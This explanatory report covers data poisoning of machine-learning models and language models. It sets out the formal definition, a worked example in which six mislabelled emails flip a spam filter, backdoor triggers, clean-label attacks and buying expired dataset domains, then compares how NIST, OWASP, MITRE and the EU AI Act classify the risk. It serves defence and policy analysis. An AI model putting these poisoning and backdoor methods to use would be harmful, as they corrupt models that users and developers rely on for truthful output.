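# Poisoned training data as a risk to information integrity and the AI supply chain

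## What data poisoning is and how it works

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. An attacker adds, changes or removes training examples so that the model makes more errors overall, gets one particular case wrong, repeats a chosen falsehood, or misbehaves when a hidden cue appears in its input. The attacker needs only a way to get material into the training data, not access to the model or the developer's computers. Many people can do this when a model is trained on text from the open web. US guidance on AI risk covers the attack under false information, unvetted third-party components and computer security. Whether it belongs in all three depends a good deal on how the attack works.

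### From source to model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous, general collection of writing, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it on a far smaller set of example requests with good answers. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses these comparisons, called preference data, to train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. Each stage draws on different sources, and the risk of poisoning depends on who can write to them.

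Almost anyone can publish on the web, and a page, forum post or wiki edit may end up in the next crawl. There is too much text to read it all. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs about 11 trillion tokens (text fragments) of training data. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. If a domain on such a list expires, an attacker can buy it and post new content, which the next developer to download the dataset then collects.

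Fewer people can tamper with licensed or purchased collections. The supplier's staff can alter them, and so can an intruder in the supplier's systems. But a contract identifies who sold the data, not who wrote each line, and a licensed archive of a public forum still contains text written by the public.

Human annotators write the example answers for fine-tuning and make the judgments in preference data, so the annotators, the contractors who manage them and anyone who can edit their files can alter these datasets. The datasets are small and the developer chooses them carefully. Few people handle them, but a single bad example makes up a larger share of the data than it would in a large dataset. When another model generates the training text, whoever trained that model or wrote its prompts can influence the data. A fault in the generating model can pass into the new one even if no outsider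 touches the new dataset. Any account holder can submit user feedback, such as ratings of a chatbot's answers or "not spam" reports in an email program, and one person can submit it from many accounts.

Developers clean the data they collect, but cleaning was not designed to catch poisoning. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, points out that normalising and deduplicating text can remove the surface oddities that would have revealed tampering. Evaluation at the end of the pipeline can also miss poisoning, because developers test the model on clean data, where a well-designed attack does not affect performance.

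### The formal definition

Researchers write poisoning down as an optimisation problem with two levels, one nested in the other. The inner level is ordinary training, and the outer level is the attacker's choice of what to slip in:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{F},\; |P| \le k} \; A\big(\theta^{*}(P)\big) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \theta^{*}(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in D \cup P} \ell(\theta; z)$$

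On the right, $D$ is the clean training set, $P$ is the set of poisoned examples, and $D \cup P$ is everything the developer trains on. The training loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on a single training example $z$, and "arg min" means the parameters that make the total loss smallest. The result, $\theta^{*}(P)$, is the model the developer ends up with. It is written as a function of $P$ because a different poison set produces a different model.

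On the left, $A$ is the attacker's loss, which shrinks as the finished model comes closer to what the attacker wants. The budget $k$ caps the number of poisoned examples, $|P|$. The feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the poison sets the attacker could submit, such as those made only of fluent text or normal-looking images, and a good filter would shrink it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings (2026)* states an assumption that this notation leaves implicit, that the developer trains on every feasible point because they have no advance knowledge of the attack.

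The formula covers only insertion. For editing or deletion, let $R$ be the set of clean examples the attacker removes. The developer then trains on $(D \setminus R) \cup P$, which is $D$ without $R$ and with $P$ added, and the budget has to cover both $R$ and $P$.

Researchers express the budget either as a poison count, $k$, or as a poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the whole training set. As a dataset grows, a fixed count becomes a smaller rate, so the choice of measure affects how safe a very large dataset appears. In pretraining experiments, about 250 poisoned documents have planted a backdoor in language models of quite different sizes.

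Attackers rarely solve the two-level problem exactly, because they would have to find out what model each possible poison set produces, and there are too many sets. *Pick Your Poison (2026)*, a paper on backdoors in language models, notes that choosing 9 examples to poison from 900 candidates allows about $10^{21}$ combinations, while a practical attacker might be able to test a few hundred. Early attacks worked on classical models for which the inner problem has an exact solution. Neural networks have no such solution, so *Dataset Security for Machine Learning (2020)* treats most of the field's techniques as heuristics for the two-level problem. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning (2025)* explains that one of them, back-gradient descent, lets the attacker approximate the effect of changing the poison without fully solving the inner problem. Other attackers skip optimisation, choose a plausible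 poison by hand and add copies until it works.

### A spam filter with six bad emails

Suppose a simple spam filter has learned from 100 spam emails and 100 legitimate ones. For each word, it stores how many emails of each kind contained it. "Voucher" occurred in 6 spam emails and 2 legitimate ones, and "refund" in 8 and 2. A new message arrives in which only "voucher" and "refund" are informative. For each class, the filter multiplies the number of emails in the class by the share containing "voucher" and the share containing "refund", then picks the class with the higher score. Spam scores 100 × 6/100 × 8/100 = 0.48 and legitimate mail scores 0.04, so the message goes to the junk folder.

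Now the sender opens an account with the email provider, sends that account a few messages containing both words, and marks each one "not spam". The filter then retrains.

| Mislabelled emails added | Spam score | Legitimate score | Verdict on the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 2 × 2 / 100 = 0.04 | spam |
| 3 | 0.48 | 5 × 5 / 103 = 0.24 | spam |
| 5 | 0.48 | 7 × 7 / 105 = 0.47 | spam |
| 6 | 0.48 | 8 × 8 / 106 = 0.60 | legitimate |

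Adding six emails, 2.9% of the enlarged training set, changes the filter's verdict. In the definition's terms, $D$ is the original 200 emails, $P$ is the six new ones, and $k$ is 6. The inner optimisation is counting words, which has an exact solution for a filter this simple. The attacker's loss is how far the spam score exceeds the legitimate one.

The attack barely changes how the filter scores other mail. If "casino" occurred in 40 spam emails and 1 legitimate one, and "bonus" in 30 spam emails and 3 legitimate ones, a message with both words scores 12 for spam against 0.03 for legitimate before the attack, and almost the same after it. A developer who checked the filter's overall accuracy would find nothing wrong.

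The example also shows why the number of poisoned emails an attacker needs can fail to grow in proportion to the training set. If the training set becomes ten times larger and every word count grows tenfold, the attacker needs 52 emails, close to the old rate. But if "voucher" and "refund" are rare words whose counts stay at 6, 8, 2 and 2, the attacker needs only 5. The poisoned emails have to outweigh the clean evidence about those particular words, and more mail about other things does not add to that evidence. A neural network is far more complicated than a table of word counts, so the example offers an intuition about language models but does not prove how they behave.

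### What attackers want

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks by goal into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning. In the definition above, the goals differ only in the attacker's loss $A$.

An availability attack (Cinà and colleagues' "indiscriminate" type) aims to make the model worse for everyone. If $L(V)$ is the model's loss on a set $V$ of clean test examples, the attacker minimises $A = -L(V)$, which maximises the loss. Training works to reduce loss, so the attacker's optimisation problem is hard to solve. The attack is also easy to notice because accuracy falls on the measures developers monitor. Cinà and colleagues found the practical threat to deep neural networks unproven, because the attacks that worked required altering a large part of the training set. Few attackers could do that when the data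 comes from many sources.

In a targeted attack, the model stays accurate except on a few inputs the attacker chooses, such as the voucher message above. The attacker minimises $A = L(V) + L(T)$, where $T$ contains the target inputs paired with the wrong answers the attacker wants. The first term preserves the model's general performance, which helps hide the attack.

A backdoor has the same form, except that each input in $T$ carries a trigger, such as a small sticker on a photograph or an odd phrase in a question. The model learns to link the trigger to the attacker's chosen behaviour and otherwise works normally. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, because somebody has to supply the trigger. This requirement is easier to meet with language models, since a trigger can be a common word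 or topic that innocent users will bring up themselves.

The three-way scheme grew out of image classification and has no separate category for belief manipulation. In this attack, the attacker wants the model to assert a falsehood, or favour a product or party, whenever any user raises the subject. Here $T$ contains every ordinary question about the subject. The most similar attack in the older literature is the subpopulation attack of Jagielski and colleagues, which causes errors on a whole class of similar inputs instead of on hand-picked ones. Unlike a backdoor, belief manipulation needs no trigger, so an auditor can find it by asking about the subject, provided they think to ask and know the true answer.

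### How they alter the data, and what they need to know

Inserting new examples is the easiest method when the data source is open. Relabelling, editing or deleting existing records requires access to them, which an annotator or intruder would have. Changing only the labels, known as label flipping, is crude but requires little knowledge of the model. Flipping labels at random can be far less effective than flipping the best set of labels, but finding that set is computationally intractable, so researchers use approximations.

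A person who checks the training examples will see wrong labels. Clean-label attacks avoid this by using poisoned examples that each look right. One technique for images, feature collision, alters a picture imperceptibly until a network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a target picture, which the attacker wants the model to misclassify. If the altered picture shows a dog, a human checker sees a dog correctly labelled "dog", but a model fine-tuned on it tends to label the target "dog" as well, whatever the target shows. The technique is much less effective when the attacker does not know the details of the network that produces the representation. Clean-label backdoors also typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that use wrong labels.

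In language models, what counts as a label depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the label is the next word of the document, so any text an attacker publishes is already correctly labelled. In fine-tuning, the label is the written answer. In preference data, it is the judge's verdict, and an annotator who swaps verdicts is flipping labels in the traditional sense.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the model, training data and training procedure, which is seldom realistic but shows the worst case. Black-box attackers know almost nothing about these, and gray-box attackers know some of it. Attackers without full knowledge often train a surrogate (a stand-in model) on similar data, craft the poison against it, and rely on the poison also working on the target model. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the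 Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, regard white-box attacks as typical for openly released models such as Llama and DeepSeek. This seems to overstate what a poisoning attacker knows, because poisoning has to happen before the model's parameters exist. Even an attacker who can download the parameters counts as gray-box under NIST's definitions if they have not seen the training data.

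How much an attacker controls depends on how the victim trains the model. Cinà and colleagues distinguish victims who train a model from scratch on outside data, victims who fine-tune a ready-made model, and victims who outsource all of the training to a third party. In the last case, a dishonest contractor controls the whole process, but the customer will test the model on delivery. That test would expose an attack that lowers accuracy, but not a backdoor.

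### What data poisoning is not

Prompt injection targets a model that has already been trained. An attacker places instructions in text the model reads while in use, such as a web page it has to summarise, and the model follows them. NIST attributes this weakness to language-model applications passing data and instructions through the same channel. Removing the text stops the behaviour, whereas a poisoned model's fault is present in every conversation.

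Corrupting a retrieval store also leaves the model unchanged. Many chatbots fetch documents when a user asks a question and base their answer on them, so an attacker can change an answer the same day by planting a false document where the system will fetch it. Hershkovitz, whose definition of data poisoning includes "upstream knowledge repositories", counts this as poisoning. This broad definition suits a memorandum on national security, since the user gets a false answer either way. But the remedies are very different. An operator can delete a bad document in minutes, while removing a falsehood the model has learned may require retraining it. The same web page can also serve both kinds of attack, since a chatbot may retrieve it today and a crawler may collect it to train next year's model. A false answer from a chatbot with web access is therefore not enough to establish whether anyone has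 poisoned the model.

In what NIST calls model poisoning, an attacker changes a model's weights directly rather than through its training data. The attacker may be a supplier or intruder who alters the model before others download it, or a participant in shared training who sends in malicious updates. The resulting backdoor may behave exactly like one from poisoned data, but searching the training set will not reveal it.

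Accidental bad data can do the same damage. If six customers had pressed the wrong button on emails about vouchers, the filter above would have failed in the same way. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), the previous edition of NIST's taxonomy, excludes unintentional flaws and biases in data because they are not attacks. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, as mainly a reliability problem, even when noisy data causes it. Model collapse, the gradual loss of quality and variety in models that train, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models, also counts as accidental because it needs no attacker. These distinctions depend on intent, which training data does not record, so a developer who finds bad data may never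 learn whether someone planted it deliberately.

### Early history

In the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, Perdisci and colleagues fed misleading network traffic to a system that generated signatures for spotting computer worms. Nelson and colleagues then attacked spam filters in the opposite direction to the example above. They filled spam with long runs of words from ordinary mail, so that the filter learned to block legitimate messages even though the spam was correctly labelled. Biggio and colleagues used gradient-based optimisation to attack support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and Mei and Zhu proved in 2015 that the two-level approach yields optimal attacks on simple models. Outside the laboratory, Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after users taught it offensive language in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of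 emails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. Both systems kept learning from the public after release, which gave attackers quick results. In 2017, Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors with BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the classifier assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. Later researchers hid triggers in text, for models that detect toxic comments, translate or answer questions, and others showed that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets behind large models. As of April 2026, it was unclear how far these attacks had reached language models in actual use. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" in his summary, but in the same document's chapter on how training works he describes attacks on the training stages of deployed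 language models as "largely theoretical". The four cases in his summary include Tay and a research study on drug dosing, neither of which involved a large language model.

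## How risk taxonomies classify data poisoning

The labels for false information, unvetted components and computer security come from the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), a volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds, buys or runs generative AI. It describes twelve risks, from easier access to weapons knowledge to the energy that training consumes, and suggests 212 actions for managing them. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, so readers can check which risks it connected with data poisoning.

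### Three overlapping categories

NIST defines Information Integrity as the risk that generative AI makes it easier to produce and spread content that fails to distinguish fact from opinion or fiction, or that supports misinformation and disinformation campaigns. Misinformation is false content that people spread without meaning to deceive, and disinformation is false content they spread to deceive. Information Security covers cyberattacks that AI makes easier and attacks on AI systems themselves. Value Chain and Component Integration covers third-party data, models and software that a buyer cannot trace, improperly cleaned data, and unvetted suppliers.

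NIST says it named each risk after its outcome, its object or its source. It does not say which basis it used for which risk, but false information is most naturally an outcome, a computer system an object of attack, and a supplier a source. One attack can have all three, so it is unsurprising that NIST puts poisoning in several categories. This would look like a mistake if NIST had sorted every risk on the same basis.

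In a footnote to the Profile, NIST suggests that organisations could regroup the twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse by people, and harms to society. Value Chain goes under malfunctions, while Information Integrity and Information Security go under misuse. Data poisoning is hard to place in only one group, because poisoning a dataset is misuse by the attacker but also gives the buyer a faulty component. NIST acknowledges that some risks belong to more than one group.

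NIST also matches each risk to properties it wants AI systems to have, such as being safe or explainable. It matches Value Chain to all seven properties. It lists "secure and resilient" under Information Security but not under Information Integrity, so an organisation that classified poisoning only as an Information Integrity risk would see nothing in that list to suggest involving its security team.

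### Where NIST mentions poisoning

The Profile defines data poisoning in section 2.9, on Information Security. NIST describes an adversary who "compromises a training dataset" to manipulate a model's "outputs or operation", and adds that tampering with the data or with parts of the model could worsen other risks from the system's outputs. The definition and its sources come from computer security. For further reading, NIST links to an article by the security company CrowdStrike and to its own earlier taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which was meant to give later standards a common vocabulary.

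Only two of the 212 actions name data poisoning. The table compares them with five others that relate to training data or hidden faults. The code before each action shows its place in the framework, which has four functions: Govern (GV), Map (MP), Measure (MS) and Manage (MG).

| Action | What NIST suggests | Names poisoning? | Information Integrity tag | Information Security tag | Value Chain tag |
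|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-2.7-007 | Attack the system in a test, to see how well it resists | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MG-3.1-002 | Test for value-chain risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| MS-1.1-007 | Evaluate the quality and integrity of training data | No | Yes | No | No |
| MS-2.5-005 | Verify where training and test data came from | No | Yes | No | No |
| MP-2.2-001 | Document reliance on upstream data sources | No | Yes | No | Yes |
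| GV-1.6-003 | List data origins, known faults and underlying models in an inventory | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MS-2.7-001 | Assess threats such as backdoors and compromised dependencies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

NIST explicitly links data poisoning to the value chain in MG-3.1-002, where it is the first example of a value-chain risk, ahead of malware. The link to security is also explicit, since NIST defines data poisoning in the Information Security section and both actions that name it have the Information Security tag. Neither action has the Information Integrity tag, so the link to information integrity is an inference.

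Each tag applies to a whole action, not to every item in it. MG-3.1-002 also mentions labour practices, privacy compliance and geopolitical alignment, so its Data Privacy tag probably has more to do with privacy compliance than with poisoning. Both actions that name poisoning also have the tag for harmful bias. This connection is easy to miss in discussions of false information, because someone could poison a hiring model to mark down one group of applicants without ever making it state a falsehood.

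### How false information comes in

One argument for including Information Integrity is that NIST already links it to the quality and provenance of training data. It is the only tag NIST gives to MS-1.1-007, on training data quality, and MS-2.5-005, on provenance. NIST also gives it to actions on documenting the sources of training data and tracking changes to datasets. If bad or untraceable training data threatens Information Integrity, deliberately corrupted data should too.

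This is a reasonable inference, but it goes beyond what NIST wrote. Honest errors, out-of-date documents and machine-generated text also lower the quality of training data, and the same actions would address them. MS-1.1-007 suggests chaos engineering (causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds) and asking stakeholders for feedback. Neither is an obvious way to find a backdoor that doesn't change ordinary behaviour.

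Actions with more than one tag offer a second way to classify data poisoning. Nine of the 212 actions have both the Information Integrity and the Value Chain tags. Under MP-2.2-001, an organisation documents how its system relies on upstream data and whether other systems rely on its own. GV-1.6-003 covers what to record in an inventory of AI systems: data sources, reported faults and underlying models. Such records should help to trace poisoned data that passes from one company to another.

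MS-2.7-001 looks like the strongest link because it mentions backdoors and has all three tags, but its use of "backdoors" is ambiguous. NIST may have meant hidden ways into a system, as in ordinary computer security, or the behaviour that poisoning can train into a model, or both. The entry lists backdoors beside eavesdropping, data breaches and attackers who intercept messages, which fits the first meaning.

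The definition of Information Integrity is also hard to apply to data poisoning, because NIST mainly has in mind people who use generative AI to make false content. Its examples are deepfakes, targeted propaganda and a synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. In each example the model does what its user asks, whereas a poisoning attacker makes the model mislead users who asked an honest question. The harm to the public may be the same, but the victim and the place to intervene are different.

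Appendix A of the Profile, which explains the themes behind the actions, does not mention poisoning. The public working group that advised NIST limited itself to governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure. The appendix's discussion of provenance is mostly about watermarks and other ways to tell people where a picture or text came from, but it also defines data provenance as tracking the origin and history of input data. The appendix comes closest to linking false information to corrupted training data when it recommends such tracking for training data, because NIST expects the records to help trace bad outcomes to their source and improve information integrity.

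### What NIST changed after the draft

NIST's April 2024 draft of the Profile tied these risks together more closely than the final version published that July. In the draft, action MS-2.7-001 recommended auditing supply chains for "data poisoning and malware" and had the Information Integrity, Information Security and Value Chain tags. In the final version, NIST kept the tags on that action but dropped the words about supply-chain audits.

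NIST may have removed this link unintentionally while shortening the document, since it merged and cut entries until the actions under Measure 2.7 fell from 25 to 9. Even so, the final Profile can't be cited as listing poisoning as an Information Integrity risk, because NIST removed that classification.

NIST also cut other useful wording from the final version. The draft section on the value chain gave the example of a model trained on unverified third-party content, which might produce outputs that are impossible to verify. That example shows how a supplier's problem becomes a problem of false information. The final section instead mentions training data that is too large for people to vet and the reuse of a few models by many companies. The draft also included one action for identifying provenance risks across the whole supply chain, including data suppliers and annotators, and another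 for logging access and updates to training data and checking how vendors protect it. Neither is in the corresponding part of the final version, although actions elsewhere partly overlap with them.

NIST's draft definition referred to tampering through "this type of unauthorized access". That wording fits an intruder who breaks into a database, but not somebody who plants false pages on their own website, since that person has not accessed anything without permission. The final version removed those words and added a model's outputs to what an attacker might manipulate. It fits both cases better, though the word "compromises" still suggests a break-in.

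### Data integrity and Information Integrity

Data integrity and Information Integrity are easily confused. Data integrity is a security property, meaning that nobody has altered the data without authority, whether or not the data is true. Information Integrity, as NIST uses the term, is partly about truth. NIST describes high-integrity information as accurate, verifiable and traceable to a source, with its uncertainties disclosed.

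A hash, a short code computed from a file, can show whether a dataset has changed but not whether its contents are true. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash, so a developer who recorded a dataset's hash last month can compute it again today and compare the two. If the dataset already contained the false claim that a dangerous drug combination was safe, and the file hasn't changed since, the hashes will still match.

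Data integrity and accuracy can fail separately. Suppose an attacker writes a false article on a website they own, and a crawler copies it exactly. Data integrity is intact because the copy is faithful and nobody exceeded their authority, but a model trained on it may learn a falsehood. An intruder who edits a correct medical record to make it wrong damages both integrity and accuracy. An intruder who corrects an error violates data integrity while making the data more accurate. A backdoor that makes a coding model write insecure programs in response to a trigger is a security failure even if the model never makes a false statement.

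NIST's draft shows how easy it is to confuse the two meanings. One action, tagged Information Security, recommended security audits to measure the integrity of training data. Another, tagged Information Integrity, recommended evaluating the quality and integrity of training data. NIST kept the second action in the final Profile as MS-1.1-007, while section 2.9 still treats the integrity of training data as a security matter. Someone who reads only the tags could conclude that protecting a dataset from tampering is mainly a job for the people who deal with misinformation.

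NIST's taxonomy of attacks uses "integrity" in yet another sense, defining an "integrity violation" as an attack that makes a model give wrong outputs of the attacker's choosing. An organisation that wants to guard against poisoning does better to ask separately whether the records are unaltered, whether they are true, and whether the model behaves as it should, because one can hold without the others.

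### A poisoned dataset reaches a hospital

A hypothetical case shows how the labels change as data moves. The case is invented, but researchers have planted medical falsehoods in real models' training data. A company sells a dataset of 40,000 medical questions and answers for fine-tuning. An intruder breaks into its systems and edits 200 answers about warfarin, a blood thinner, to say it is safe to take with ibuprofen, a common painkiller. The combination actually raises the risk of serious bleeding.

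For the seller, this is an Information Security problem, because someone without authority changed the records and data integrity failed. The seller needs to restrict who can edit the dataset, log every edit, and compare the file with a reviewed copy before shipping it. If one of the seller's own annotators had written the 200 false answers instead, these controls would not have caught them. The annotator was authorised to write answers, so the log would show nothing unusual and the files would match, and only a second reader who knew about warfarin would notice the errors.

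When a developer buys the dataset, the Value Chain label fits best, because the developer did not make the data and cannot see how the seller looks after it. NIST suggests contracts that specify quality standards, security requirements and provenance expectations, along with continuing checks on suppliers to detect unauthorised changes. The developer can also have a pharmacist read a random sample. The false answers are 0.5% of the dataset, so a sample of $n$ answers has a chance of about $1 - 0.995^{n}$ of including at least one, which is 39% for 100 answers and 95% for 600. These figures assume that the pharmacist recognises every false answer, and they would be much lower if the intruder had changed 20 answers instead of 200.

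The developer then fine-tunes a chatbot on the dataset, and the model learns the fault. The developer now needs to test the model itself, as in the adversarial tests of MS-2.7-007, which NIST tags as Information Security. A general test of medical knowledge would probably miss the fault, so testers have to ask about this drug combination or test drug interactions systematically.

A hospital licenses the chatbot for its patients. The Value Chain label applies again, but the third-party component is now a model. The hospital cannot read the 40,000 answers and may not know that they exist. It can ask for the developer's model card, which describes how the model was trained and tested, and require the developer to notify it of serious incidents that arise from third-party data. It can also retest the chatbot for its own purposes, since NIST recommends reassessing third-party models for any use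 the first tests did not cover. The inventory in GV-1.6-003 should record which model and version are in use, so that the hospital can identify them if something goes wrong.

A patient on warfarin asks the chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache, and it says yes. The problem now falls under Information Integrity. The intruder's lie was disinformation, but the hospital passes it on in good faith, so it reaches the patient as misinformation. NIST's controls for this category are fact-checking and comparing outputs with known correct answers. The hospital could check the chatbot's drug answers against a drug-interaction database and send any conflict to a pharmacist. It should also find out who else received the answer.

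That check would work just as well without an attack, because an annotator's slip or a model's tendency to make things up could produce the same sentence. NIST has a separate category for hallucination, which it calls Confabulation, but the hospital can't tell from the answer alone whether the error belongs there. To find the cause, the hospital has to ask the developer, and the developer has to ask the seller. Each needs records of what it received, and if the seller kept no log, the error can't be traced any further. NIST warns that tracing a fault to any one source can be difficult when a system has many third-party parts.

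Having several labels is useful in practice because the hospital can stop the harm even if it doesn't know about the break-in, and the seller can stop the break-in without knowing what the chatbot will say.

### Other taxonomies, official guidance and EU law

NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life. The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that lists common software weaknesses, publishes the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which is read mostly by people who build software on top of language models. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, arranged by what each technique achieves in an attack. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) run the AI Risk Repository, which gathers risks from many frameworks and sorts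 them by cause and subject.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued *AI Data Security*, which gives advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. In October 2025 Australia's cyber security centre and its partners published guidance on AI supply chains. Unlike these documents, the EU's AI Act is binding law, and Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to have protection against data poisoning where appropriate.

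| Source | Where poisoning sits | Treatment of the supply chain | Treatment of false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST attack taxonomy (2025) | For generative AI, among supply-chain attacks | The same heading | A possible result of an attack |
| OWASP list (2025 edition) | An entry of its own, Data and Model Poisoning | A separate entry | A separate entry, Misinformation |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique of its own, Poison Training Data | A separate technique, which can involve data | A possible result of an attack |
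| MIT AI Risk Repository | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | No main category | A separate subject area |
| Joint data guidance (May 2025) | Maliciously modified data | A separate risk | Planted inaccuracies count as a kind of poisoning |
| Supply-chain guidance (October 2025) | A risk of the training data | The subject of the whole document | Not a main heading |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Cybersecurity of high-risk systems | A separate article on the value chain | No label, though Article 15 also requires accuracy |

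All seven documents treat poisoning as an attack on a system, and most connect it in some way with suppliers. False information usually has a separate heading or no heading at all, so it is not unusual that NIST's Generative AI Profile leaves readers to connect poisoning with Information Integrity. The May 2025 guidance comes closest to making that connection, because it classifies deliberately inserting inaccurate information into training data as a form of poisoning.

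The agencies separate the data supply chain from maliciously modified data, but the two categories overlap. Under the supply chain, they warn about attackers who buy the expired domains in a public dataset, which is a way to maliciously modify data through the supply chain. The split makes more sense as a distinction between data corrupted before it reaches the developer and data corrupted afterwards. Better security on the developer's own servers will not prevent the first kind.

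MITRE's *SAFE-AI*, a method for choosing security controls that builds on NIST's standards and on ATLAS, similarly lists poisoning among the attacks on AI and treats supply-chain weaknesses and the unclear provenance of models as a separate concern. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) instead groups the two, with poisoning as the first threat under "model generation". A security team choosing controls has reason to separate the attack from its route, while a buyer who deals with suppliers may find it more natural to put them together.

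OWASP calls poisoning an integrity attack because tampering with training data affects how accurately a model predicts. That is true of many attacks, but it conflates two senses of integrity, unaltered data and accurate output. A model backdoored through altered data can still be accurate on every test its developer runs. The repository's classification by cause is more helpful for separating attacks from accidents. It sorts risks by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before or after release. Poisoned pretraining data would normally count as human, intentional and before release. The same bad data without an attacker would count as unintentional. NIST's attack taxonomy uses this distinction to exclude accidents altogether.

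In Article 15(5) of the AI Act, "data poisoning" means attacks on the training dataset and "model poisoning" means attacks on pre-trained components. The provider, normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve such attacks. The article's phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder better than a person who posts falsehoods on a public website, and a court or standards body may have to decide how broadly it applies.

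The duty does not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and the second to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. If the hospital's chatbot counted as a medical device of that kind, its developer would have until August 2028.

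### Whether several labels leave nobody responsible

The usual argument for giving data poisoning three labels is that each leads to a different control, so an organisation that used only one label would leave gaps. A sceptic could object that three labels leave the risk without an owner, because the security team assumes that purchasing has vetted the data, purchasing assumes that the security team has scanned it, and the people who check the chatbot's answers assume that both checks were done.

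In the hospital example, access logs, supplier contracts and fact-checking catch different failures, so none can replace the others. The labels are not duplicates either, since not all of them apply to every attack. When an employee corrupts the company's own dataset, no outside supplier is involved. An attacker can post a false article on a public website without breaching its security. A backdoor in a coding model may have nothing to do with false information.

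However, the Profile supports the sceptic's complaint about responsibility. For each group of actions, NIST lists the kinds of work the actions concern. It does not list AI development for either group with actions that name poisoning. The list for MS-2.7-007 includes deployment, monitoring and testing, and the list for MG-3.1-002 includes deployment, monitoring and third parties. The developer's own testers might do some of this work, but the lists leave out the people who choose and clean the training data. For MP-2.2-001, on documenting upstream data sources, the only entry is "End Users", who are the least able to know what those sources are. NIST lists AI development for only one of the seven actions in the first table, MS-1.1-007, on the quality and integrity of training data.

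NIST does not intend these lists to assign duties. It cautions that not every kind of work applies to every action, and leaves organisations to decide what is relevant to whom. That is sensible for a voluntary document with very different readers, but it means a hospital can learn from the Profile which controls exist without learning who should apply them.

The overlap causes the most trouble where several labels call for the same control. An organisation needs records of where data came from to trace a false answer (Information Integrity), judge a supplier (Value Chain) and find out who tampered with a file (Information Security). The team responsible for each label may assume that another team keeps these records. The organisation can keep the labels and avoid this problem by naming one person for each handover of data or a model to confirm that the checks have been done.

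The AI Act is clearer on this point, placing the Article 15(5) duty on the provider even when a supplier's data caused the fault. Article 25 then requires the provider to have a written agreement with suppliers of components for a high-risk system, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The law thus uses two of NIST's three ideas, security and the value chain, but starts with one responsible party. Many free and open-source tools and components are exempt from the agreement requirement, which leaves a gap because the people who make them may have no agreement with the provider.

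### The Profile after 2025

NIST wrote the Profile because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required it to produce a generative AI companion to its framework. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but this did not withdraw the Profile, which had never been binding.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 may matter more. It recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan leaves open how far this would extend to companion documents such as the Profile. If NIST applied the recommendation there too, Information Integrity would be one of the categories most affected, since NIST defines it partly by misinformation and disinformation. Poisoning would then lose its Information Integrity label, which already has the weakest support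 in the text. Its definition under Information Security and its place among the value-chain risks could stay as they are, because neither depends on the word "misinformation".

Organisations were still using the 2024 text well after both events. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026), dated 27 March 2026, maps the Profile's contents to a widely used catalogue of security and privacy controls. This is evidence of continued use, but not of what NIST plans to do with the document. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile tied to its Cybersecurity Framework, its general guide to managing computer-security risk. The Cyber AI Profile could therefore cover the security side of poisoning, whatever happens to the 2024 text.

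## What theory says about how much poison is enough

The risk from poisoning depends on how much bad data an attacker has to supply. If an attack needs a fixed share of the training set, a very large dataset is hard to poison, since hardly anyone could write 1% of the web. If it needs a fixed number of documents, making the dataset larger doesn't help. Each case roughly describes some attacks.

### A counting model

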